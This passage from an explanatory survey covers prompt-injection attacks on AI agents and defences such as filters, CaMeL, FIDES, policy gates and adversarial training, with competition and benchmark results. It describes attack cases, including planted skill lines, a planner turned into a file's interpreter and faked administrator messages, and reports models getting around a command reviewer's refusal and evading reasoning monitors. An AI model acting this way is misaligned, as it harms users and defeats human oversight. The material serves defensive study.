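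The idea behind the proof still matters for ordinary models. To judge a text reliably, a filter has to work out how the model will interpret it. A capable model can understand rare languages, codes and indirect phrasing that a small filter can't, and an attacker can hide an instruction in any of them. In small experiments in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later version of the paper, two real filters generally missed more hostile prompts when the prompts took more work to read.

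Developers keep filters small to save time and money. Llama Guard 4, one of the larger ones, has about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. A filter as capable as the model it protects would cost about as much to run, and developers would have to make sure it was trustworthy too.

In Liu's results, suitable training data mattered more than computing power against fixed attacks, and model size didn't explain most of the differences. Two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which were also given the user's request, caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in AgentDojo and τ-bench. Horizon-Labs did better on both with only 308 million weights.

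Ball and colleagues also prove that a filter checking a model's answers can fail, even with more computing power than the model, if the harm itself is hard to detect. An example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. This result applies less directly to everyday filtering, because the proof relies on a measure of harm constructed for the purpose.

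Both theorems apply to filters that have no access to the model's internal state. A detector with that access can use the results of the model's own processing of the text. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), a classifier trained on the internal state of one layer of Llama 3 8B caught 98.7% of hijacking attempts with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A simpler method that used the same layer caught only 37%. A 5% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that makes many tool calls. If a task included 20 harmless calls and the detector checked each one, it would raise one false alarm on average.

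## Whether an agent should ever obey what it reads

When a programmer asks an agent to install some software, the agent should normally follow the README, a file of instructions from the software's developers. A shopping agent has to comply when a checkout page tells it to log in first. A filter that removed every instruction from outside text would make both tasks impossible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore describes a ban on following instructions in data as too strict for many tasks.

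An agent can't tell from an instruction's wording whether to follow it. "Upload a copy of each file to the backup server" is a sensible rule if the user's employer wrote it and runs the server, but a way to steal the files if a stranger did. The agent has to know who has authority over the task and what that person has allowed.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how existing defences cope with helpful instructions. They wrote 60 tasks that an agent can complete only by following at least one instruction it finds along the way. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts. The table shows their results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

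| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks because its planner writes the whole program before reading any data. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't complete, so the score doesn't measure how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use. Meta-SecAlign did surprisingly well for a model trained to ignore instructions in data. It had presumably learned to ignore only a narrower class of instructions, and adaptive attackers have already broken it.

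### Files made entirely of instructions

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent follows to do a job such as making presentations. The agent sees a short description at the start and loads the rest when a task seems to need it. Most users install skills that strangers have published online. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt* (2025) points out that a defence that looks for instructions in data is useless against skills, because every line of a skill is an instruction.

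Checking a skill before installing it may not be enough either. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 refer the agent to untrusted instructions stored elsewhere. Whoever controls those instructions could change them after the check.

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, tested whether agents take authority into account. They added plausible but risky lines to skills, such as one telling the agent to back up every edited presentation to an outside server. They ran the same lines with system prompts that authorised the action, forbade it or didn't mention it.

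An agent that judged authority perfectly would always follow an authorised line and never follow a forbidden one. On average, three of the models followed the added lines 46.8% of the time with no policy, 26.1% when the policy forbade them and 43.1% when it authorised them. Forbidding the lines reduced compliance in these models, but authorising them did not increase it. Authorisation did often make other models more willing to comply.

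The researchers also asked language models to judge whether skills were safe to install. The models approved 88% to 99% of the unmodified skills and caught most of the modified ones. But most models also rejected a modified skill when the policy explicitly allowed the added action. They seem to have recognised risky-looking lines without properly considering who had approved them.

### A planner that wrote an interpreter

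In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues ran this task on CaMeL with its policy checks off. The planner had to write its program before the system fetched the file, so it couldn't know which tools the file would call for. It wrote a loop that could call any of them. In simplified form, such a plan looks like this:

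```
steps = ask_quarantined_model("List the steps in this file", file)
for step in steps:
    if step.action == "send money":
        send_money(step.details)
    if step.action == "change password":
        update_password(step.details)
    # and so on for the other tools
```

The planner had written an interpreter, and the file had become its program. Whoever controlled the file's text could choose which tools were called, although the planner never read the file and the quarantined model couldn't call anything. Injections succeeded in two runs, one with GPT-5.2 and one with MiMo-v2.5. Garby and colleagues had classed both as attacks they expected planning in advance to stop, because a normal plan for the user's task wouldn't include the tools the attacker needed.

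It is hard to say what the planner should have done instead. Any program that precisely follows the instructions in a file it hasn't read must let those instructions determine its actions. Separating the two models protects the user only when the plan allows less than the file's instructions might call for.

CaMeL's policy checks block such attacks, but a rule against acting on untrusted files also stops the agent from following legitimate instructions in them. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed this task for that reason, and they consider the failure intended behaviour.

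### The failures that remain

The two attacks that succeeded against Randori, the agent built in LLMbda, also relied on a false payment request in a file the user had told the agent to obey. CaMeL's developers had reported the same failure in their own tests and said CaMeL was not meant to prevent it.

They reported one other successful attack, in a travel task. The agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, including text the attacker had planted, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted the quotation as a successful attack. TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials had the same cause. TACIT, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), has agents write programs in Scala, whose compiler checks what each piece of code may access. Costa and colleagues excluded the hotel attack when they scored FIDES.

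Garby and colleagues argue that four independent systems are left with the same few failures because of a "semantic limit" of information-flow defences, not a weakness in any one design. Software can track where a payment request came from, but somebody has to understand the request to know whether it is the right one.

The agreement between the four systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because their developers all used AgentDojo and so met the same awkward tasks. Also, only Randori and CaMeL made the false payment, and the hotel case is mostly a quirk of the scoring.

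The payment case alone supports their conclusion. Like the two addresses in Bob's email, the honest file and the false one carry the same label, so a rule based only on labels must allow both or block both. Without endorsement, Randori blocked both, which also kept it from completing some legitimate tasks. To tell the files apart, the system would need something like a record of what the user owes.

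Limiting how much the file can influence the agent only partly solves the problem. If the agent accepts only values from a fixed list of *n* items, each choice gives an attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, or 3 bits for a list of eight known payees. The list works well if the user pays only those eight, because the attacker's account isn't on it, but it doesn't let the agent pay a bill from a new supplier.

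For Garby and colleagues, an agent's authority to act on a file comes from the user's request. Someone who says "pay the bill in this file" has decided to trust the file, and endorsement records that decision. But the user meant to trust the bill they expected to find there, and the system can't detect whether someone has replaced it.

### Lowering the model's privileges

One simple rule is to give a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading. David C took this rule from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Costa and colleagues tested something close to it by adding policy checks to an ordinary agent. Once the agent had read untrusted text, the checks blocked most actions with serious consequences. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

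| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent did well on travel because the policy let it use many of the travel tools after reading untrusted text. FIDES did better on the other three groups because it keeps untrusted text away from the planner, so the planner keeps its privileges longer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar loss. GPT-4o completed 33.2% of AgentDojo's tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a different policy based on provenance.

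The rule may hinder agents less than these tests suggest. Costa and colleagues treated the body of every email as untrusted, whoever had sent it, whereas the rule would let a colleague's email trigger anything the colleague was allowed to do. To apply the rule this way, a system would have to identify who wrote each passage. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but a colleague may forward a stranger's message, and a shop's web page may include customers' reviews.

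### Borrowing from browsers

Web browsers already run code that they find while loading a page. A page can load scripts from other sites, and its owner can publish a Content Security Policy, which lists the sources the browser may load them from. The owner can also put outside content in a sandboxed frame to limit what that content can do to the rest of the page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests treating newly found instructions in a similar way, so that an agent can follow them without giving them all of its authority.

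The paper identifies two advantages that browsers have over agents. First, a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection, so it can identify the script's source, whereas an agent often can't tell who wrote a sentence in a document. Second, a browser's sandbox is ordinary code that enforces fixed limits, while the instruction hierarchy relies on a model's training.

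A website's owner decides in advance which scripts the page needs, but users often give agents vague tasks and expect them to find the remaining instructions themselves.

Some of this could still work for skills. If an employer listed the servers that may receive backups, ordinary code could check the destination in Schmotz and colleagues' example against that list without interpreting the instruction. Publishers could also sign their instructions, though a signature proves only who wrote them, not that they are safe.

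Sandboxes also don't stop leaks through permitted actions, and this gap matters more for agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* describes an agent with permission to read a private file and send text to an online model. If it sends the file to the model, it leaks the contents without taking any forbidden action. Preventing this requires tracking the data inside the sandbox, as TACIT and CaMeL do.

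### Asking the user

The user may know things that no label can show, such as whether a bill is for the expected amount. Asking the user to confirm works well in such cases, but it stops the task until somebody answers. In the AgentDyn tests, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, such as before requesting a one-time passcode by email, so Li and colleagues had to instruct them to finish without asking.

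A system can keep these interruptions rare if it asks only about sensitive resources. *LivePI* (2026) describes a policy gate with seven extra rules for things such as cryptocurrency wallets and private information. In 123 ordinary tasks, the gate reviewed 8 of 899 tool calls and blocked one. No attack succeeded in the separate security tests. But the researchers wrote the rules knowing which resources they would attack, and an ordinary user would have to guess.

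OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". When the request is narrower, a stranger's instructions are less likely to seem relevant to it. But narrower requests also leave more of the work to the user. Companies that expect to run thousands of agents with little supervision won't have enough people to answer every confirmation request.

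### Treating injection as fraud

OpenAI increasingly compares prompt injection with the tricks that people play on each other. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) predicts that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In one of OpenAI's tests of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but it followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

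OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent with a customer-service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the refunds each customer can receive. Similarly, if ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check can block the transfer or show the user the information and ask for approval.

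The comparison fits some recent attacks well. OpenAI describes an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting and stated that the user's assistant was authorised to process employee records. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made one particular request. To block it, a filter would have had to detect that the claim of authority was false, which is much harder than detecting an odd phrase.

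The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and training can help people resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the model's developer can fix. The comparison therefore risks shifting responsibility to users.

This objection is convincing for the resignation letter, since no competent assistant would resign on an employer's behalf because an email said so. It is less convincing for the false payment file, because the agent was doing what the user had asked and relied on the file, as a human clerk might.

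People can be deceived too. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, describes a caller who pretended to be a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. The two still consider language models far more gullible than people. A worker who finds a request strange can stop and ask the boss, while developers train models to answer. They consider this an engineering deficiency, and developers can apparently correct some of it. According to The Decoder, the updated Atlas agent noticed the resignation email and asked the user what to do.

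Gullibility aside, a widely used model is also easier to practise attacks on than a person. A swindler who telephones a clerk usually gets one conversation, and a clumsy attempt puts the clerk on guard, but an attacker can practise on another copy of the model without alerting the intended victim. OpenAI tests its own agent this way, using an automated attacker that tries each draft attack in a simulator, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the draft. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. An agent may complete such a task before its user looks at the screen.

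Copying a model also makes failures happen together. If each of 1,000 clerks has a 2% chance of believing a false story, about 20 will believe it, and some of the others will probably report it. An injection that reliably fools one copy of a model may fool all 1,000 copies. But copying also makes fixes easier to distribute. OpenAI trained a new version of the Atlas agent against the attacks it had found and gave that version to every user, while a company can't retrain 1,000 clerks overnight.

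Limits designed for employees may need to change for agents. A £50 limit on each refund works well when customers have to deceive clerks one at a time. If the same message deceives an agent in 10,000 conversations, the company could lose £500,000 without any refund exceeding the limit, so it would also need a limit on total refunds.

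## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to hijack

Greater ability gives attackers more ways to phrase an injection. Once a model learns Welsh, it can summarize Welsh emails for its users, but a stranger can also hide an instruction in Welsh. Greater ability can also improve the model's judgement about sources. A capable assistant may recognize that a request for a password doesn't belong in a delivery notice. Companies also give capable models more tools and let them work alone for longer, so a successful injection can do more damage.

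A model's comprehension and judgement affect how often injections succeed, and its tools affect how much harm they do. A model can therefore become harder to hijack and still cause larger losses if it also gets more powerful tools. Most published tests measure only the success rate, which depends heavily on who attacks, how many attempts they get and what the agent can do.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

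The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, published in 2023, a model had to repeat sentences without following any instructions they contained. Larger models tended to follow the instructions. A small model could succeed by copying the text without recognising an instruction, so the larger models' failures probably reflect better comprehension more than worse judgement.

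The contest showed that a model's comprehension can improve before its judgement does. But it is weak evidence about today's agents, because it took place before OpenAI published its instruction hierarchy, used fixed sentences, and gave the models no tools.

### Two competitions in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran on its website from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings with simulated tools, such as one for looking up medical records. Participants could talk to an agent directly or plant text in the data it would read, and they saw its response immediately. In about 1.8 million attempts, participants made agents break their rules more than 62,000 times. Planted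 text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct conversation.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly 100% of scenarios.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed widely in robustness. Extra time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all.

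*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, held in late 2025 and limited to indirect injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents used tools such as email, edited code or operated a computer through its screen. Each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page, could read the conversation up to that point, and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually know less, but participants also had to stop the agent's final reply from revealing what had happened.

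Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 (12,000 attempts) to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro (19,600 attempts). Attacks on Opus 4.5 still succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Attacks tended to work less often on models with higher scores (correlation −0.31). But this correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models, and with so few models it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its ability.

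They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. If capable models were vulnerable mainly because they understand more, the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 should often have failed on models that understand less. But participants weren't specifically looking for instructions that only a capable model could understand.

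In the same test, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition.

### Training against an automated attacker

Attackers can also use some of the abilities that might protect a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that OpenAI trained to write injections. In each round of training, software picks a task for a defending model and a place for the attack, such as one search result. The attacking model, GPT-Red, tests and revises its injection, as OpenAI's earlier attacker did with Atlas. The software checks that the final version changes only what a real attacker could change, then inserts it into the task.

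GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Both then learn from the result, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent commercial model.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the late-2025 competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's special training, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test and revise.

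GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and could set prices, order stock and talk to customers. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red used a message faked to look as if it came from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

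OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, and could test and revise its attacks, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition. It did less well on attacks and types of task that OpenAI had held out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. OpenAI had selected many of those attacks because they were unusually strong.

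Robustness rose steadily from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, but so did the amount of training against automated attackers, which began with GPT-5.2. A smaller experiment better separates the effect of training from that of capability. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against several kinds of attacker and tested it on attacks it hadn't seen. Its robustness improved most when it was trained against an attacker that was also learning. This is good evidence that training can make a model harder to hijack without making it larger.

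GPT-5.6 still had one advantage in these tests, because it had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better.

### GPT-6 and later results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement in resistance to prompt injection over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous generation's flagship. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, counting each query separately, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan also tested both models with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that edited code, used tools or operated a computer. In an average scenario, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. These attacks came from competitions held before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to it.

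Another test in the card measured models' judgement about sources. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and left them a message board to find, where posts encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, did so in 11%, and Astra never did.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives that score for Sol and 95.80% for the still cheaper GPT-6 Luna. These figures are less certain because they come secondhand, from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's card. OpenAI published the two results as a chart, with no percentages in the text, and wrote that both models had improved substantially on their predecessors.

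The Luna figure conflicts with that statement. It implies that 4.20% of attacks succeeded, but in August TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI may have changed the test between the two releases, or somebody may have misread the chart. The table includes both of Cross's figures, but they need confirmation.

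| Family and attacker | Flagship | Middle model | Cheapest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5, human competitors | Opus: 0.5% | Sonnet: 1.0% | Haiku: 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6, GPT-Red | Sol: 3.77% | Terra: 3.32% | Luna: 2.94% |
| GPT-6, GPT-Red | Astra: 0.21% | Sol: 2.87% (Cross) | Luna: 4.20% (Cross) |

In the GPT-5.6 family, the flagship was slightly easier to hijack than the cheapest model. In Claude 4.5 and, if Cross's figures are right, GPT-6, the flagship was harder to hijack. Rates in different rows aren't comparable because the attackers and scenarios differ.

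A single model's results can also vary between tests. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. But on safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

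1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table also applies the formula to OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Sol (3.77%) and GPT-6 Astra (0.21%).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
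| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

However, attempts are rarely independent. An average rate of 1% could mean that every scenario has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, or that one scenario in 100 always fails and the others never do. In the second case, repeating an attack on the same scenario would make no difference.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show a milder form of this effect. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200, so some scenarios were presumably much harder to attack than others. Additional safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

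An attacker who learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Wallace and colleagues had an attacking model write each attack either independently or after seeing the results of its earlier attempts. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which strangers emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. The assistant had been explicitly told never to disclose credentials or run commands because of an email. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, and the volume of email led Google to suspend an account. Willison now thinks that developers' training has made these attacks much harder.

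Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to hijack it in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but the graphical-interface agent that failed in 78.6% of cases used the same model. An agent's task and environment can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

Even a long series of failed attacks leaves some uncertainty. OpenAI tested its "dots", agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, with 100 simulated inboxes that each received 500 emails. In each inbox, 166 emails were attacks written by a version of GPT-Red that knew the agent's rules and tools. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a separate test, GPT-Red revised its emails after seeing the agent's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

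The agent read each inbox's emails in a single run, so the 16,600 emails were not independent trials. Even if 3% of inboxes would have produced a successful attack, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks in 100 inboxes.

### New test cases for a model that passed the old ones

Developers also need tests that resemble the attacks their agents will face. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, November 2026) classifies injections along nine yes-or-no dimensions, including whether the user can see the text, whether it tries to change the agent's memory, and whether it concerns the same topic as the user's request. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four combinations of yes and no, for a total of 144 combinations. Nine existing test sets together left out 19 of these.

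The researchers then took 40 office tasks from AgentDojo, chose one existing attack for each, and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite it. Each rewritten injection applied only under a stated condition, stayed on the topic of the user's task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. For example, an injection might change the time of a meeting the user had asked the agent to book.

GPT-5.6 Luna, with no extra defence, resisted all 40 old attacks and completed every task, but the new attacks succeeded in 7 of 40 cases (17.5%). The contrast partly reflects how the researchers chose the model. They picked Luna because it was cheap and had performed perfectly on the old cases, so the attack success rate could only stay at zero or rise. The sample is also small. But GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the new attacks to fit a description rather than revising them until they worked on Luna, so a determined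 attacker could probably do better.

The defences differed much more on the new cases:

| System | New attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |

PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injections, while the DeBERTa detector is a much smaller filter. In Chang and colleagues' test, PromptArmor, the more capable of the two, interfered less with legitimate work but did not catch more attacks than the DeBERTa detector. Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injections, failed in 17.5% of cases, the same rate as Luna, which had no defence. None of the attackers in this test adapted to the defence they faced, and Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study showed that adapting can make a large difference.

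### More tools, larger losses

Expected losses can rise even when attacks succeed less often. Suppose attacks on an old assistant succeed 3.77% of the time and each success costs £100, for an expected loss of £3.77 per attack. If attacks on a new assistant succeed only 0.21% of the time, but each success triggers a £10,000 payment, the expected loss rises to £21. The new assistant may also read many more messages from strangers, which gives attackers more opportunities.

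Each of OpenAI's dots has its own cloud computer and browser, works through email and Slack, and can delegate jobs to other agents. Human testers working for OpenAI initially found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation, plus either a very permissive user request or advanced techniques across several services.

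Tools can also help an injection spread. Cross reports that, in tests with simulated tools, OpenAI's testers found injections that made agents pursue an attacker's goal and copy the injection into emails, files and Slack posts.

### The software around the model

Reference monitors and sandboxes are software, so they may contain flaws. NSO's engineers had to find a bug in Apple's image decoder and program a weird machine themselves. An attacker who hijacks a model with advanced security skills could make the model look for such a bug.

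The skills needed are improving quickly in some models. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench tests models against 22 targets: 5 runtimes (software that runs other programs), 14 parsers and 3 proxies that control outgoing traffic. GPT-6 Astra succeeded against 10 of them (4 runtimes, 5 parsers and 1 proxy), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each succeeded against only one. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done original security research while breaking into the institute's hardest simulated company network.

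Having these skills doesn't mean a model will use them against its own restrictions. OpenAI's Codex has a second model that reviews commands before they can run outside the sandbox. In a test where this reviewer had just refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs. Most of these attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs the model exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. The test contained no injection, so it doesn't show what Astra would do if an attacker hijacked it.

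Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. A monitor designed for that test, with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught nearly every attempt.

Simple mistakes in the surrounding code remain a risk. Cross reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Because of how the framework connected the model's output to its tools, an attacker could use prompt injection to run unauthorised code.

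Capable models can also help defenders remove flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. If a proof's assumptions hold, an attacker can't violate the property it covers, however skilled or persistent they are.

Such a proof rules out only the failures it covers. A proof that a sandbox has no memory errors would not have protected the user whose agent's planner turned a file's instructions into tool calls, because the agent used only tools it already had.
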